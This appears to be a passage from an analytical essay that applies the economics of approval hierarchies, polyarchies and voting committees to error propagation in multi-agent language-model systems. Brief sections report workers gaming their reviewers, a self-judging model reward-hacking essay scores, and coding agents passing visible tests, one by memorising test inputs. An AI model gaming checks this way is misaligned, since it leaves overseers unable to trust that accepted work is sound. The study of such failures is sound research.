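# Organizational Architecture and Error Propagation in Multi-Agent Language Model Systems

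## How an organization combines its members' errors

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text, the prompt, and produces more text in reply. On its own it can do nothing else, so developers give it tools. The model writes a request, such as to search the web or run some code, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes into the next prompt. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) uses the word "agent" for any such prompt-and-response component, with or without tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses it more narrowly, for a model with a memory and a set of tools that repeatedly chooses its next action based on the result of the last one. The narrower sense fits most of the systems that matter here, because an agent that works in a loop can make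 a mistake early on and base many later steps on it.

In a multi-agent system, two or more agents work on one task. Weber points out that an agent is defined by its prompt and that the underlying model is in principle interchangeable, so a manager, a reviewer and three workers may be five copies of one model with five sets of instructions. The system's architecture is the set of choices its builder makes about which agents do which work, what they tell each other, and who decides. These choices affect which of the agents' mistakes end up in the final result.

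### Common ways of joining agents

The simplest arrangement is a pipeline, where each agent's output becomes part of the next agent's prompt in an order the developer fixed in advance. For example, one agent might pull the figures out of a set of invoices, a second add them up by supplier, and a third write a letter.

In an orchestrator-worker system, a manager agent (the orchestrator) breaks the task into subtasks, writes instructions for worker agents and combines their results. The workers often run at the same time. The research feature of Anthropic's Claude works this way. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, a lead agent analyses the user's question, devises a strategy and launches several specialized sub-agents that search in parallel. Weber distinguishes a variant, the planner-executor, in which the workers also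 report back and the manager revises its plan and delegates again until it gets the desired result.

Debate has no manager. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, defines it roughly as several agents answering the same question, criticizing each other's answers and refining their own. Debate still needs a way to decide when to stop. In the version that *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) tests, three agents each see everything the others have written so far, and a majority vote decides the answer.

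In the last common arrangement, workers never communicate with one another, and an aggregator collects their outputs. The aggregator's role varies a lot. Kim and colleagues deliberately limited theirs to joining the outputs together without comparing them, so that any gain must come from having several attempts. Other designers have the aggregator count votes or choose the best attempt, which makes the organization quite different even though the diagram looks the same. There are also hybrids, in which workers hear from both an orchestrator and their peers.

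Central control seems to be the most common choice in practice. Weber reports that, among published case studies of deployed systems on one development platform, the most frequent designs in 2025 were the orchestrator-worker and a close relative in which a central router passes each request to the right specialist. Case studies from a single platform are limited evidence, but Weber also surveyed the coding agents of four major providers, and all of them use a single agent that reasons and acts in a loop and delegates to sub-agents.

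Any of these systems may also contain agents that only check the work. Weber calls them guardrail agents and leaves them out of the architecture, reasoning that a developer can add them to any design without altering it. However, they are central to the question of which errors get through.

### Two reviewers and one project

Economists worked on this question long before language models existed. In the 1980s, Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz objected that standard economic theory did not account for mistakes. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) describe the textbook manager as someone who looks up the right production technique in a book of blueprints. They assumed instead that people misjudge things, and asked how different organizations combine those misjudgments. They also introduced this use of "architecture" to mean the structure of an organization.

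In a market, if one firm turns down a good product idea, another may take it up. If a single bureau makes all such decisions, nobody will ever use an idea it rejects. But a market also gives bad ideas a second chance, while a bureau can have a second official review what the first approves. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) gives the full, general comparison of the two arrangements. The simplest version has only two members and two kinds of project.

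Suppose a fraction $a$ of the projects an organization receives are good. If the organization accepts a project, it gains $x_G$ if the project is good and loses $x_B$ if it is bad. A member who examines a project approves it with probability $p_G$ if it is good and $p_B$ if it is bad. Members have some skill, so $p_G$ is larger than $p_B$, but they are not perfect. Each member decides independently and reports only a yes or a no.

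*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) restates the same problem for AI reviewers. Its examples of a "project" include code to merge, a claim to certify and an answer to release.

Now put the two members in series, so that the second looks only at what the first has approved and both must say yes. This is an approval hierarchy (Sah and Stiglitz say simply "hierarchy"). A project that each member approves with probability $p$ gets through with probability

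$$p \times p = p^2.$$

Put them in parallel instead, so that either can approve a project and whatever the first turns down goes to the second. Sah and Stiglitz call this a polyarchy. The project gets through if the first member approves it, or if the first rejects it and the second approves:

$$p + (1-p)\,p = p(2-p).$$

For any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $p^2$ is smaller than $p$ and $p(2-p)$ is larger. So the approval hierarchy accepts fewer projects of every kind than one member would, and the polyarchy accepts more of every kind. The hierarchy commits more false rejections, meaning good projects turned down, and the polyarchy more false acceptances, meaning bad projects let through. (Statisticians' labels are no help here. Sah and Stiglitz call false acceptance a type II error, and *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* calls it type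 I.)

The analysis also works when a project's value varies continuously instead of taking only two values. The probability of approval can then be plotted as a curve against value. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), a paper on how firms combine their members' views, calls this curve the screening function. A perfect reviewer's curve would jump from 0 to 1 where the value turns positive, while a real reviewer's curve climbs more gradually. Requiring unanimity shifts the curve to the right, so a project has to be better to have the same chance of approval. A polyarchy's curve lies further to the left.

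### When the second chance beats the second check

Which arrangement earns more depends on which error hurts more. The expected value of a project that arrives at the organization is $a\,x_G$ times the probability of accepting a good project, minus $(1-a)\,x_B$ times the probability of accepting a bad one. The two acceptance formulas differ by $p(2-p) - p^2 = 2p(1-p)$, so the polyarchy's advantage over the approval hierarchy is

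$$2\left[\,a\,x_G\,p_G(1-p_G) - (1-a)\,x_B\,p_B(1-p_B)\,\right].$$

The polyarchy therefore does better exactly when

$$a\,x_G\,p_G(1-p_G) > (1-a)\,x_B\,p_B(1-p_B).$$

Sah and Stiglitz explain this condition by supposing that both members examine every project. Both arrangements accept a project if both members approve it and reject it if neither does. They differ only when the members disagree, in which case the polyarchy accepts the project and the approval hierarchy rejects it. The members disagree on a good project with probability $2p_G(1-p_G)$ and on a bad one with probability $2p_B(1-p_B)$. The condition therefore tests whether the projects they disagree on are, on average, worth accepting.

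A larger share of good projects, a larger gain from each good one and a smaller loss from each bad one all favor polyarchy. How readily members approve projects also matters. When the good and bad projects carry equal weight, so that $a\,x_G = (1-a)\,x_B$, polyarchy is better if $p_B < 1 - p_G$, meaning that a member is less likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one. Polyarchy therefore suits overcautious members, because it gives rejected projects a second chance. If members are lax, hierarchy is better because it adds a second check on approved projects.

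The single member always lies exactly halfway between the two arrangements, because $p(2-p)$ exceeds $p$ by $p(1-p)$ and $p$ exceeds $p^2$ by the same amount. Apart from the resources spent on reviewing, adding a second member therefore helps in the better arrangement exactly as much as it hurts in the worse one, so adding a reviewer can do harm.

### A worked example

Take a reviewer who approves 80% of good projects and 25% of bad ones, and let half the projects be good.

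| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Value per project, gain 1 and loss 1 | Value per project, gain 2 and loss 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval hierarchy of two | 64% | 6.25% | 0.289 | 0.609 |
| One member | 80% | 25% | 0.275 | 0.675 |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 43.75% | 0.261 | 0.741 |

When gain and loss both equal 1, the approval hierarchy performs slightly better than a single reviewer. Of every 100 good projects, it rejects 16 that the single reviewer would have accepted, but of every 100 bad ones, it also rejects nearly 19 that the single reviewer would have let through. Adding the second reviewer raises the value per project from 0.275 to 0.289, compared with 0.5 for a reviewer who never erred.

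If the gain from a good project doubles and the reviewers' error rates stay the same, the polyarchy does better instead. The switch happens once the gain from a good project is about 1.17 times the loss from a bad one. If the stakes stay equal, the polyarchy does equally well once the share of good projects rises from 50% to 54%. With reviewers like these, any claim that review gates are better than parallel attempts, or the reverse, depends on knowing quite precisely the share of good projects submitted and the loss from each kind of mistake.

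### Committees

Two members allow only two rules. With more of them there are intermediate ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, study a committee of $n$ members that accepts a project when at least $k$ of them approve. If each approves with probability $p$, independently of the others, the committee accepts with probability

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

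Each term is the probability that exactly $j$ members approve, where $\binom{n}{j}$ counts the ways to choose those $j$ members. The sum reduces to $p^n$ when $k=n$, which is the approval hierarchy with $n$ levels, and to $1-(1-p)^n$ when $k=1$, which is the polyarchy.

The argument about split decisions also helps find the best $k$. The committee should accept a project with exactly $k$ approvals if such projects are worth having on average. In the example, a good project is 3.2 times as likely as a bad one to win any given member's approval (0.8 against 0.25) and about 0.27 times as likely to draw a rejection (0.2 against 0.75). At equal stakes, the committee should accept a project if multiplying these ratios, one for each vote, gives more than 1. One approval and one rejection give about 0.85, so two reviewers who disagree should turn the project down, as the approval hierarchy does.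 Among three reviewers, two approvals and one rejection give about 2.7, so the committee should accept. It should reject a project with one approval and two rejections, which give about 0.23.

A majority of three therefore accepts 89.6% of good projects and 15.6% of bad ones, and earns 0.370 per project at equal stakes. This improves on the single member's 0.275 by far more than adding a second reviewer in either position could. It is also much less sensitive to the stakes. Two-out-of-three remains the best rule for these three reviewers as long as the gain from a good project is between roughly 0.37 and 4.4 times the loss from a bad one. Voting is probably appealing partly because the designer doesn't have to know the stakes very well.

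Sah and Stiglitz prove that majority rule is optimal when members' rates of false acceptance and false rejection are equal and a project picked at random would break even on average. If random projects would lose money and members are more prone to false acceptance, the best rule requires at least a majority and often more. As a committee grows, the number of approvals it should require also grows, but by less than the number of members added.

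Reviews also have a cost. A committee examines every project $n$ times. An approval hierarchy skips the later reviews of any project its first member rejects, and a polyarchy skips the later reviews of any project its first member approves. In the example with two members, the approval hierarchy averages 1.525 reviews per project and the polyarchy 1.475. The hierarchy gains about 0.014 per project over a single reviewer but needs a little over half a review more, so its advantage vanishes if one review costs more than about 0.026, or 2.6% of what a good project brings in. Sah and Stiglitz treat this cost as central, because without it an organization could push its errors as close to zero as it liked by adding members, for instance by combining review in series with review in parallel. They also note that a committee can save time, since its members can all work at once while a hierarchy's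 must wait for one another.

The same formulas apply when work goes ahead unless somebody objects. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in an earlier version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, show that vetoes swap the two forms. If either of two guardrail agents can block an action alone, the action happens only when both let it pass, so the formulas for an approval hierarchy apply even if the system diagram shows a different structure.

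### Approving work and dividing it

The word "hierarchy" can mean something different in a system of agents than it does in this theory. In the economists' hierarchy, the person at the top receives something the person below has already approved, and passes it or stops it. An orchestrator divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results, which makes the system a delegation hierarchy. It may or may not check any of the work.

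*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), which proposes organizing agents like a company, separates review from delegation for practical reasons. Its design places critics at several stages of the work, whereas in delegation a parent agent splits up a job, starts child agents and merges their outputs. The paper grants that delegation speeds up work whose parts are independent, but argues that where a system catches errors matters far more than how many agents it has. It recommends delegating freely within a team and reserving formal review for the points where work crosses from one zone of trust to another.

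The $p^2$ formula does not apply to an orchestrator that only assembles its workers' results, because such an orchestrator does not filter out their errors. Those errors go into the final product, and the orchestrator can add its own by dividing the task badly or misreading the results.

Most real systems combine delegation with some checking, which makes experiments on them harder to interpret. In the centralized set-up of *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, three specialists work in parallel, and the orchestrator sends them feedback in every round but the last, then writes the final answer. It delegates and comments, but never has to accept or reject a finished project. Kim and colleagues likewise describe their centralized design as adding both a coordinator and a layer of verification. If a design like that beats independent workers, the gain could come from the division of labour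 or from the checking, and the comparison alone can't separate the two. The approval formulas apply most cleanly where there is a gate, a point that work cannot pass until a reviewer approves it.

### Judging one thing twice and doing a hundred things once

The expression $p^n$ applies both to several judgments of one project and to several pieces of work that must all be right, but with opposite implications. When $n$ reviewers in series each approve a bad project with probability $p_B$, the probability that it passes all of them is $p_B^n$, so adding reviewers reduces this error. When a task has $n$ steps and each comes out right with probability $p$, the probability that the whole task succeeds is $p^n$, so adding steps makes failure more likely.

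An agent's chance of completing a task falls quickly as the number of steps grows. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, steps fail independently, and it cannot repair failures, it completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, a 69-step task about half the time, and a 100-step task about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$). To complete 90% of 100-step tasks, it would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

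Dividing the hundred steps among ten agents does not by itself improve this figure, because every step must still be right and information can now be lost in hand-offs. Catching mistakes before later steps build on them does improve it. If a reviewer at every step notices half of the errors, has them fixed and never spoils a correct step, reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, and success over the hundred steps rises from 37% to 61%. Even a fairly poor reviewer can therefore help a great deal, as long as it checks the work along the way. A reviewer that sees only the finished product and can only accept or reject it leaves the share of tasks done correctly at 37% or below, though it can keep some failures from being delivered.

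The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because agents often notice that a program has crashed or a search has come back empty, and they try again. But long tasks still differ from single questions. Kim and colleagues note that voting among several agents corrects errors on tasks an agent can answer in one go, but they argue that errors tend to cascade from one step to the next when a task requires many rounds of interaction with an environment.

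### What the basic model leaves out

Sah and Stiglitz's simplest model takes $p_G$ and $p_B$ as fixed, wherever in the organization a member works, but people may well adjust to their position. The 1985 version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems* also considers members who see a noisy estimate of each project's value and choose how high it must be before they approve. Members of a polyarchy know that nobody will recheck an approval and that someone else has already rejected some of the projects they review, so they set a stricter standard than members of an approval hierarchy would. With these adjusted standards, the polyarchy does not necessarily accept more good projects, nor does the hierarchy necessarily reject more bad ones. In one case that Sah and Stiglitz solve in full, the earlier result reverses, and the polyarchy earns more when most of the incoming projects are bad.

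How much this matters depends on what reviewers can see. Suppose a member sees only a yes-or-no signal, which is right more often than not for good and bad projects alike. Sah and Stiglitz show that the member then does best to follow the signal, whatever the committee's size or voting rule, so in that case it is reasonable to treat the error rates as fixed. The reviewers in the worked example meet this condition. One would have to measure whether a language model becomes more lenient when its instructions mention a second reviewer.

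Rejection by the approval hierarchy is also final in the model. Agent systems more often send a rejected draft back with comments, so a false rejection may require only another round of work. This makes reviewers more useful than the formula implies, as long as the revision doesn't damage something that was already right.

Sah and Stiglitz also assume that a member conveys only a verdict, even when that member knows more. They regard this as an extreme form of a real limit, because nobody can pass on everything they know. Agents can pass on whole drafts, sources and arguments, and debate depends on this. A second reviewer who reads the first one's reasoning may catch more errors, or may be persuaded to make the same mistake. Either way, the two verdicts are no longer independent, so multiplying the probabilities is no longer valid.

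Sah and Stiglitz also set incentives aside, as they acknowledge. Everyone in their model wants the organization to do well and fails only through bad judgment, and they insist that organizations can perform badly even when everyone means well. A 1984 working paper version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems* does include one incentive. Inventors tailor their projects to what the organization is likely to accept, so the architecture affects which projects are submitted as well as which are accepted. Sah and Stiglitz do not consider members who deceive their overseers or collude with each other.

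The formulas depend most on the assumption that members err independently. If two reviewers approve exactly the same bad projects, they let through a fraction $p_B$ of all bad projects, as one reviewer would, and the second review stops none that the first missed.

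## The case for reviewers and approval gates

If reviewers err independently, a chain of mediocre ones can be much stricter than any of its members. The reviewer in the worked example approves 25% of bad projects and 80% of good ones. Three such reviewers in series approve only $0.25^3$, or 1.6%, of bad projects, but they also approve only $0.8^3$, or 51%, of good ones.

For agents that can act on the world, it is often worth accepting more false rejections to get fewer false acceptances, because a false acceptance can do far more harm. If an agent wipes a production database, pays a forged invoice or emails a confidential file to the wrong person, nobody can fully undo it, but a sound action that a reviewer rejected can usually be resubmitted. The case for gates is therefore strongest just before an irreversible step, and fairly weak for the first draft of a memo.

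### How many gates are worth having

With the same reviewers, the $n$-th gate turns away a further $0.2 \times 0.8^{n-1}$ of the good projects and stops a further $0.75 \times 0.25^{n-1}$ of the bad ones. If half of the projects are good and reviews cost nothing, adding that gate pays when

$$\frac{x_B}{x_G} > \frac{0.2}{0.75} \times 3.2^{\,n-1}.$$

A second gate is worth adding once a bad project loses 0.85 times what a good one gains, a third at 2.7 times, a fourth at 8.7 times and a fifth at 28 times. If a bad project loses ten times what a good one gains, an organization with one gate does worse than if it accepted nothing. With two gates it roughly breaks even, and with four it does best. If a bad project loses a hundred times what a good one gains, six gates are best, even though they reject 74% of the good projects.

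Sah and Stiglitz give several reasons why a chain can grow too long. It rejects many good projects, each extra level adds less than the one before, and the cost of reviewing keeps rising. They show that the best number of levels falls when incoming projects are better or when each review costs more. A long chain also delays every accepted project, because each must wait for all the reviews.

If an organization's costs depend only on its number of members, it does better to split a chain of reviewers past a certain length into shorter chains that work in parallel. Six reviewers in one chain accept 26% of good projects and 0.02% of bad ones. Split into two chains of three, either of which can approve a project, they accept 76% and 3.1%. If a bad project loses ten times what a good one gains, the two chains earn an average of 0.226 times that gain per project, compared with 0.130 for the chain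 of six and 0.185 for a chain of four. If a bad project loses a hundred times what a good one gains, the chain of six does better than the two chains.

In one test of gates in series, the benefit of each added gate fell much faster than these formulas imply. Singh and Pawar (*The Hallucination Snowball*, 2026) built a pipeline of four agents that turned figures from company filings into a short report, and planted 346 errors in the first agent's output. Without gates, 60.7% of the errors survived into the final report. With a gate at each of the three hand-offs, 16.2% survived. The first gate alone caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught only 76.9%.

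Singh and Pawar multiply the rates at which errors escaped each gate to predict that 10.6% of errors would survive, and compare this with the measured 16.2%. This comparison understates how far off the multiplication rule is, because some errors drop out of a report without any gate catching them, as nearly 40% did in the runs without gates. In fact, 23.1% of errors escaped all three gates, more than double the prediction. The gates mostly missed the same errors, which is unsurprising because all three were the same program checking numbers against the same reference data. Because they had the correct figures, which few reviewers do, they wrongly flagged a correct value only once in 266 interventions.

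Asking a language model to review the same work again doesn't add a second gate. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) tested repeated review on documents with planted errors, and found that extra rounds caught slightly more errors but raised false alarms at a much higher rate. A single round gave the best balance between catching errors and avoiding false alarms.

### When rejected work comes back

Agents usually redo rejected work, so a long chain of reviewers need not lose many good projects, and that loss was the main argument against long chains. Redoing the work requires more drafts and more reviews.

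Let $g$ be the share of drafts that are good, and suppose each new draft is as likely to be good as the last. With probability $g\,p_G^n$ a draft is good and passes all $n$ gates. With probability $(1-g)\,p_B^n$ it is bad and passes them all. Otherwise the worker starts again with the same chances as before. The number of attempts therefore makes no difference to the mix of accepted work, and the share of it that is bad is

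$$\frac{(1-g)\,p_B^n}{g\,p_G^n + (1-g)\,p_B^n}.$$

When half of all drafts are good, one gate gives $0.25/(0.80+0.25)$, or 24%.

| Gates | Good drafts passed | Bad drafts passed | Bad share of accepted work | Drafts per accepted piece | Reviews per accepted piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 25% | 24% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 64% | 6.3% | 9% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 51% | 1.6% | 3% | 3.8 | 7.1 |

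Going from one gate to three cuts the share of bad work by a factor of eight, but requires twice as many drafts and nearly four times as many reviews. If a draft costs a few cents and a mistake costs thousands of dollars, the extra gates are well worth the expense.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to one reviewer. If a model keeps answering until a reviewer approves, the accuracy of the accepted answers approaches the reviewer's precision, the share of its approvals that are correct. They tested all 144 pairings of 12 models as solver and reviewer, with up to ten attempts per problem. Precision predicted the measured gains, and better at ten attempts than at three.

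Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that further attempts cannot lower a checker's chance of approving a bad answer, so no number of retries can raise a weak model's accuracy above a limit set by that chance. On short programming problems, they found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once they penalized false acceptances. Adding a second, independent gate would raise that limit.

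Real workers revise using the reviewer's comments, so the next draft is not an independent sample. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tracked the outcome of every rejection on 100 problems. A reviewer from a different model family raised the share of correct final answers from 52% to 64%. It rejected only 2% of the correct answers, 43% of its rejections led to a correction, and no correct answer ended up wrong. When the worker's own model reviewed the answers, it rejected 35% of the correct ones, only 15% of its rejections led to a correction, and the final gain was not statistically significant.

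*FormaTheoria* (2026) illustrates how many rounds of review a demanding job can take. Its agents translated published mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Of 14 sections, a reviewing agent accepted 3 on the first round, 7 on the second, 3 on the third and the last on the fourth. That averages 2.1 drafts per section, close to the table's figure for one gate. As the paper acknowledges, these counts show that the reviewer intervened often, but not that its judgments were correct.

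### Hard tasks and workers that learn the reviewer

The 3% figure assumes that half of the drafts are good on every task. Suppose instead that 90% are good on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. Half of first drafts are still good, but one gate leaves 39% of accepted work bad instead of 24%, and three gates leave 11% instead of 3%. These rates are higher because the worker keeps redrafting each hard task until something passes, and the draft that passes is often wrong.

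*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a version of this for mathematical problems. The more attempts a model needs before its first approval, the more likely that approval is to be false. Human experts found the same pattern when they rechecked approved answers. Limiting retries helps, but it works much better with several gates. On a task that the worker cannot do at all, one gate lets a bad draft through within ten attempts 94% of the time, compared with 15% for three independent gates. With three gates, the system can stop and ask a person in the other 85% of cases.

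The derivation fails more seriously if the worker learns what satisfies the reviewer. Comments on a rejected draft show the worker what the reviewer noticed, and removing the visible sign of a fault may be easier than fixing the fault itself. Bad drafts then become more convincing each round, so $p_B$ rises. If it reaches $p_G$, the gates no longer separate good drafts from bad, and half of the accepted work is bad however many gates there are.

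This can happen without training or an agent that intends to cheat. Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that merely selecting among outputs by score can favor those that exploit the evaluator's mistakes. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 both edit and judge college application essays. Within five rounds, the judge's scores climbed well above those of human raters, who thought the last round of edits had made the essays worse. A copy of the judge that was shown each essay on its own gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between judge and human scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge were given different amounts of the earlier exchange, and it was smaller with GPT-4.

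Those models are old, but *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem with much stronger coding agents. Each agent built software while running a set of visible tests, and the experimenters then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. With Claude Code, the pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower, and longer search did not reliably close the gap. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. Most of the gap could come from ordinary bad design rather than this kind of gaming, because features that work separately can fail together. Either way, software that did not work passed the visible tests.

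These results favor a final gate that reviews the work without having seen it before and keeps its exact checks hidden from the worker. But a worker can't fix a fault that nobody describes to it, so sending work back is less useful with such a gate.

### An orchestrator that checks its workers

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, offers a simple model of an orchestrator that checks its workers' results before combining them. Each of $n$ workers does a separate subtask and gets it wrong with probability $p$. The combined result fails if it contains any error, so without checks it fails with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If the orchestrator detects each error with probability $d$ and removes what it detects, the probability of failure becomes

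$$1-\bigl(1-p(1-d)\bigr)^n.$$

If three workers each err 10% of the time and an orchestrator catches half of the errors, the failure rate falls from 27.1% to 14.3%. With ten such workers it falls from 65% to 40%, so a larger team needs a better checker to get the same proportional reduction.

The model assumes that workers err independently and that $d$ is the same for every subtask. It leaves out the orchestrator's own mistakes and the resources that repairs use. Banu divides the failure rate by $p$, the chance of failing at one subtask, to get an amplification factor of 2.71 without checking and 1.43 with it. This factor does not compare a team with a single agent on the same task, since a single agent that did all three subtasks at the same error rate, without checking, would also fail 27.1% of the time. The model does show how much checking reduces failures, whether a team or a single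 agent does the work.

That value depends almost entirely on $d$, and sources differ on how high it is likely to be. Banu argues that an orchestrator is well placed to find inconsistencies because it sees every worker's output. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* is less optimistic. If one worker assumes that the fiscal year ends in December and another assumes March, the orchestrator gets conflicting figures without seeing the assumptions behind them. Kim and colleagues measured less error amplification under an orchestrator than among independent workers, but Banu warns against inferring a value of $d$ from their results.

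### A team of rivals

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (January 2026) describes a financial analysis system of more than 50 agents that the company Isotopes AI built and runs. Planners turn a user's request into a plan and write the acceptance criteria before any work starts, and the user approves the plan. Executors then coordinate the work. Writer agents produce code that runs on a separate system, so the models receive summaries of the data rather than the data itself. Critics compare the results with the criteria. There are separate critics for plans, code, charts and final outputs, and each has a veto. Rejected work goes back to the team that produced it, and the user steps in if it keeps failing.

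These roles are separate because an agent told both to finish a task and to judge whether it is finished has no incentive to reject its own work. Writers and critics also run on models from different providers, in the hope that they will not share blind spots. The paper argues for vetoes rather than votes because a majority might overrule the one critic with the relevant expertise.

This argument is sensible, but it changes how to calculate the chance of catching an error. The chart critic and then the output critic review a mistake in a chart, but the code critic may never be in a position to notice it. Specialist critics therefore check for a wider range of errors without giving each error many independent chances of being caught. Good work still has to satisfy all of them, so false rejections accumulate.

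In one test, the system had to match nine invoices from three vendors against a company's expense records. The code critic found that the extracted data lacked invoice numbers for one vendor, issue dates for another and dollar totals for the third. The writers needed four attempts to fix the first fault and two for each of the others. Without the critic, the later steps would have produced plausible but wrong matches with no error message. Gates work best on faults like these, which a reviewer can recognize from a criterion fixed in advance.

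The main data come from 522 production sessions. The critics passed the work on the first attempt in 130 and sent something back in the other 392. Of those 392, 344 recovered after the code or chart critic intervened and 7 more after the output critic did. Users rejected the results of the remaining 41, or 7.9% of all sessions. The paper reports a 92.1% success rate and describes over 90% of errors as intercepted, but the 92.1% includes the 130 sessions in which the critics intercepted nothing. Of the 392 flagged sessions, 89.5% ended in a result that the user did not reject.

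The paper also multiplies the share of sessions flagged by the share that escaped each layer of critics, and notes that the product matches the 7.9%. The match is guaranteed, because $\frac{392}{522}\times\frac{48}{392}\times\frac{41}{48}$ is just $\frac{41}{522}$, so it is not evidence that the critics err independently. A more informative result is that the output critic resolved only 7 of the 48 sessions that the earlier critics had not. The paper attributes the 41 failures to ambiguous requests, matters of taste and unusual accounting cases, and suggests that about 93% is the practical ceiling for automated checking on such work. One system's results can't establish a general ceiling, especially since a critic that asked the user what an ambiguous request meant could presumably resolve some of these cases.

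The 392 flagged sessions used 20,326 credits, the unit in which customers pay, and 38.6% of these went on retries. Retries therefore added 63% to the cost of the first attempts. This figure excludes the cost of the critics in the first round, so the full cost of the gates is higher. Retries took up a smaller share of the processing time, about 22%. The 28% of flagged sessions that needed six or more retries accounted for 68% of the credits spent on retries.

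### What production logs can show

These sessions were real work for real users, which few experiments can offer. They show that a loop of rejection and revision usually ends, and roughly what it costs, but not how many errors the critics stopped, because the paper treats every rejection as a true error. Its "base error rate" of 75% is therefore a rejection rate. If three independent critics each approved 80% of good work, at least one would reject something in 49% of flawless sessions. The paper acknowledges that false rejections could not be measured, and predicts that further rounds will correct them.

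The false acceptance rate is just as uncertain, because the study counts a false acceptance only when a user objects. Users are likely to miss a wrong total that looks plausible, so the true rate could be well above 7.9%.

The 522 sessions also have no comparison group. The paper does compare its system with a single agent on the invoice task, where the system was right in 18 of 20 trials and the single agent in 6 of 10. If both were equally reliable, a gap at least this large in the system's favor would arise about 8% of the time. Besides their critics, the two also differ in their models, planning and data handling, among other things. The authors all work for the company that built the system, which is another reason to want a cleaner test.

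Isotopes AI could run one fairly cheaply. Accountants could grade a random sample of first drafts without seeing the critics' verdicts, and on low-stakes sessions the system could record those verdicts without enforcing them. This would measure $p_G$ and $p_B$ for each critic and how often two critics miss the same error, which matters most in deciding whether a second gate is worth adding.

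## The case for parallel attempts and voting

A chain of gates reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Voting can reduce both, as the majority of three did in the running example. Advocates of redundancy argue that such gains can continue almost without limit. If enough members judge separately, an organization can be far more reliable than any one of them.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

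The Marquis de Condorcet gave the oldest version of this argument in 1785. A group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter picks the correct one with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, and the majority decides. If $p$ is above one half, adding voters (keeping the number odd) makes the majority more likely to be right, and this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If $p$ is below one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, so a single voter is best.

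Accuracy can rise slowly as voters are added. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with eleven and about 98% with 101.

When a large committee reviews projects, majority rule works only if $p_G$ is above one half and $p_B$ is below it. If reviewers approve 90% of good projects and 70% of bad ones, a large majority vote would let nearly everything through, but the committee can solve this by requiring more approvals. As the committee grows, the share of members who approve settles near $p_G$ for good projects and near $p_B$ for bad ones. Any quota between the two will therefore separate good projects from bad, as long as members are more likely to approve a good project than a bad one. With the 90% and 70% approval rates, a committee of 101 that requires 81 approvals accepts over 99% of good projects and under 2% of bad ones.

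### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Condorcet assumed that voters make mistakes but that their votes are counted correctly. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures from 1952 that were published in 1956, John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable computer when every part sometimes fails, including the parts that count the votes. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he guessed that this was possible from the fact that animal brains reliably perform long computations with noisy components.

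His basic part is a majority gate, which takes three yes-or-no signals and outputs the value that at least two of them share. The gate malfunctions with probability $\varepsilon$. Suppose that the three signals should all be the same, and that each is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others. The output is then wrong with probability

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3),$$

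where $3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3$ is the probability that at least two of the signals are wrong. If the gate fails 0.5% of the time and its inputs are wrong 5% of the time, the output is wrong 1.2% of the time. A second round of voting brings this down to 0.54%. Further rounds cannot get it below about 0.51%, because the last gate can always fail.

If a gate fails more than one time in six, repeated voting moves the signal closer to random. A whole machine needs much more reliable gates, because the gates that do the computing combine signals that can differ even when they are all correct. Errors therefore accumulate in those gates instead of cancelling, and other gates have to correct them. Von Neumann's first construction needs gates that fail less than 0.73% of the time.

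His design uses votes throughout the computation instead of only at the end, and this matters a great deal for agents. In the earlier 100-step task, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and finishes correctly 37% of the time. If three agents each do the whole task, at least two of them are right only 30% of the time, so requiring a majority does worse than trusting a single run. If the same three agents take a majority vote after every step, the task still uses 300 agent-steps but succeeds 97% of the time.

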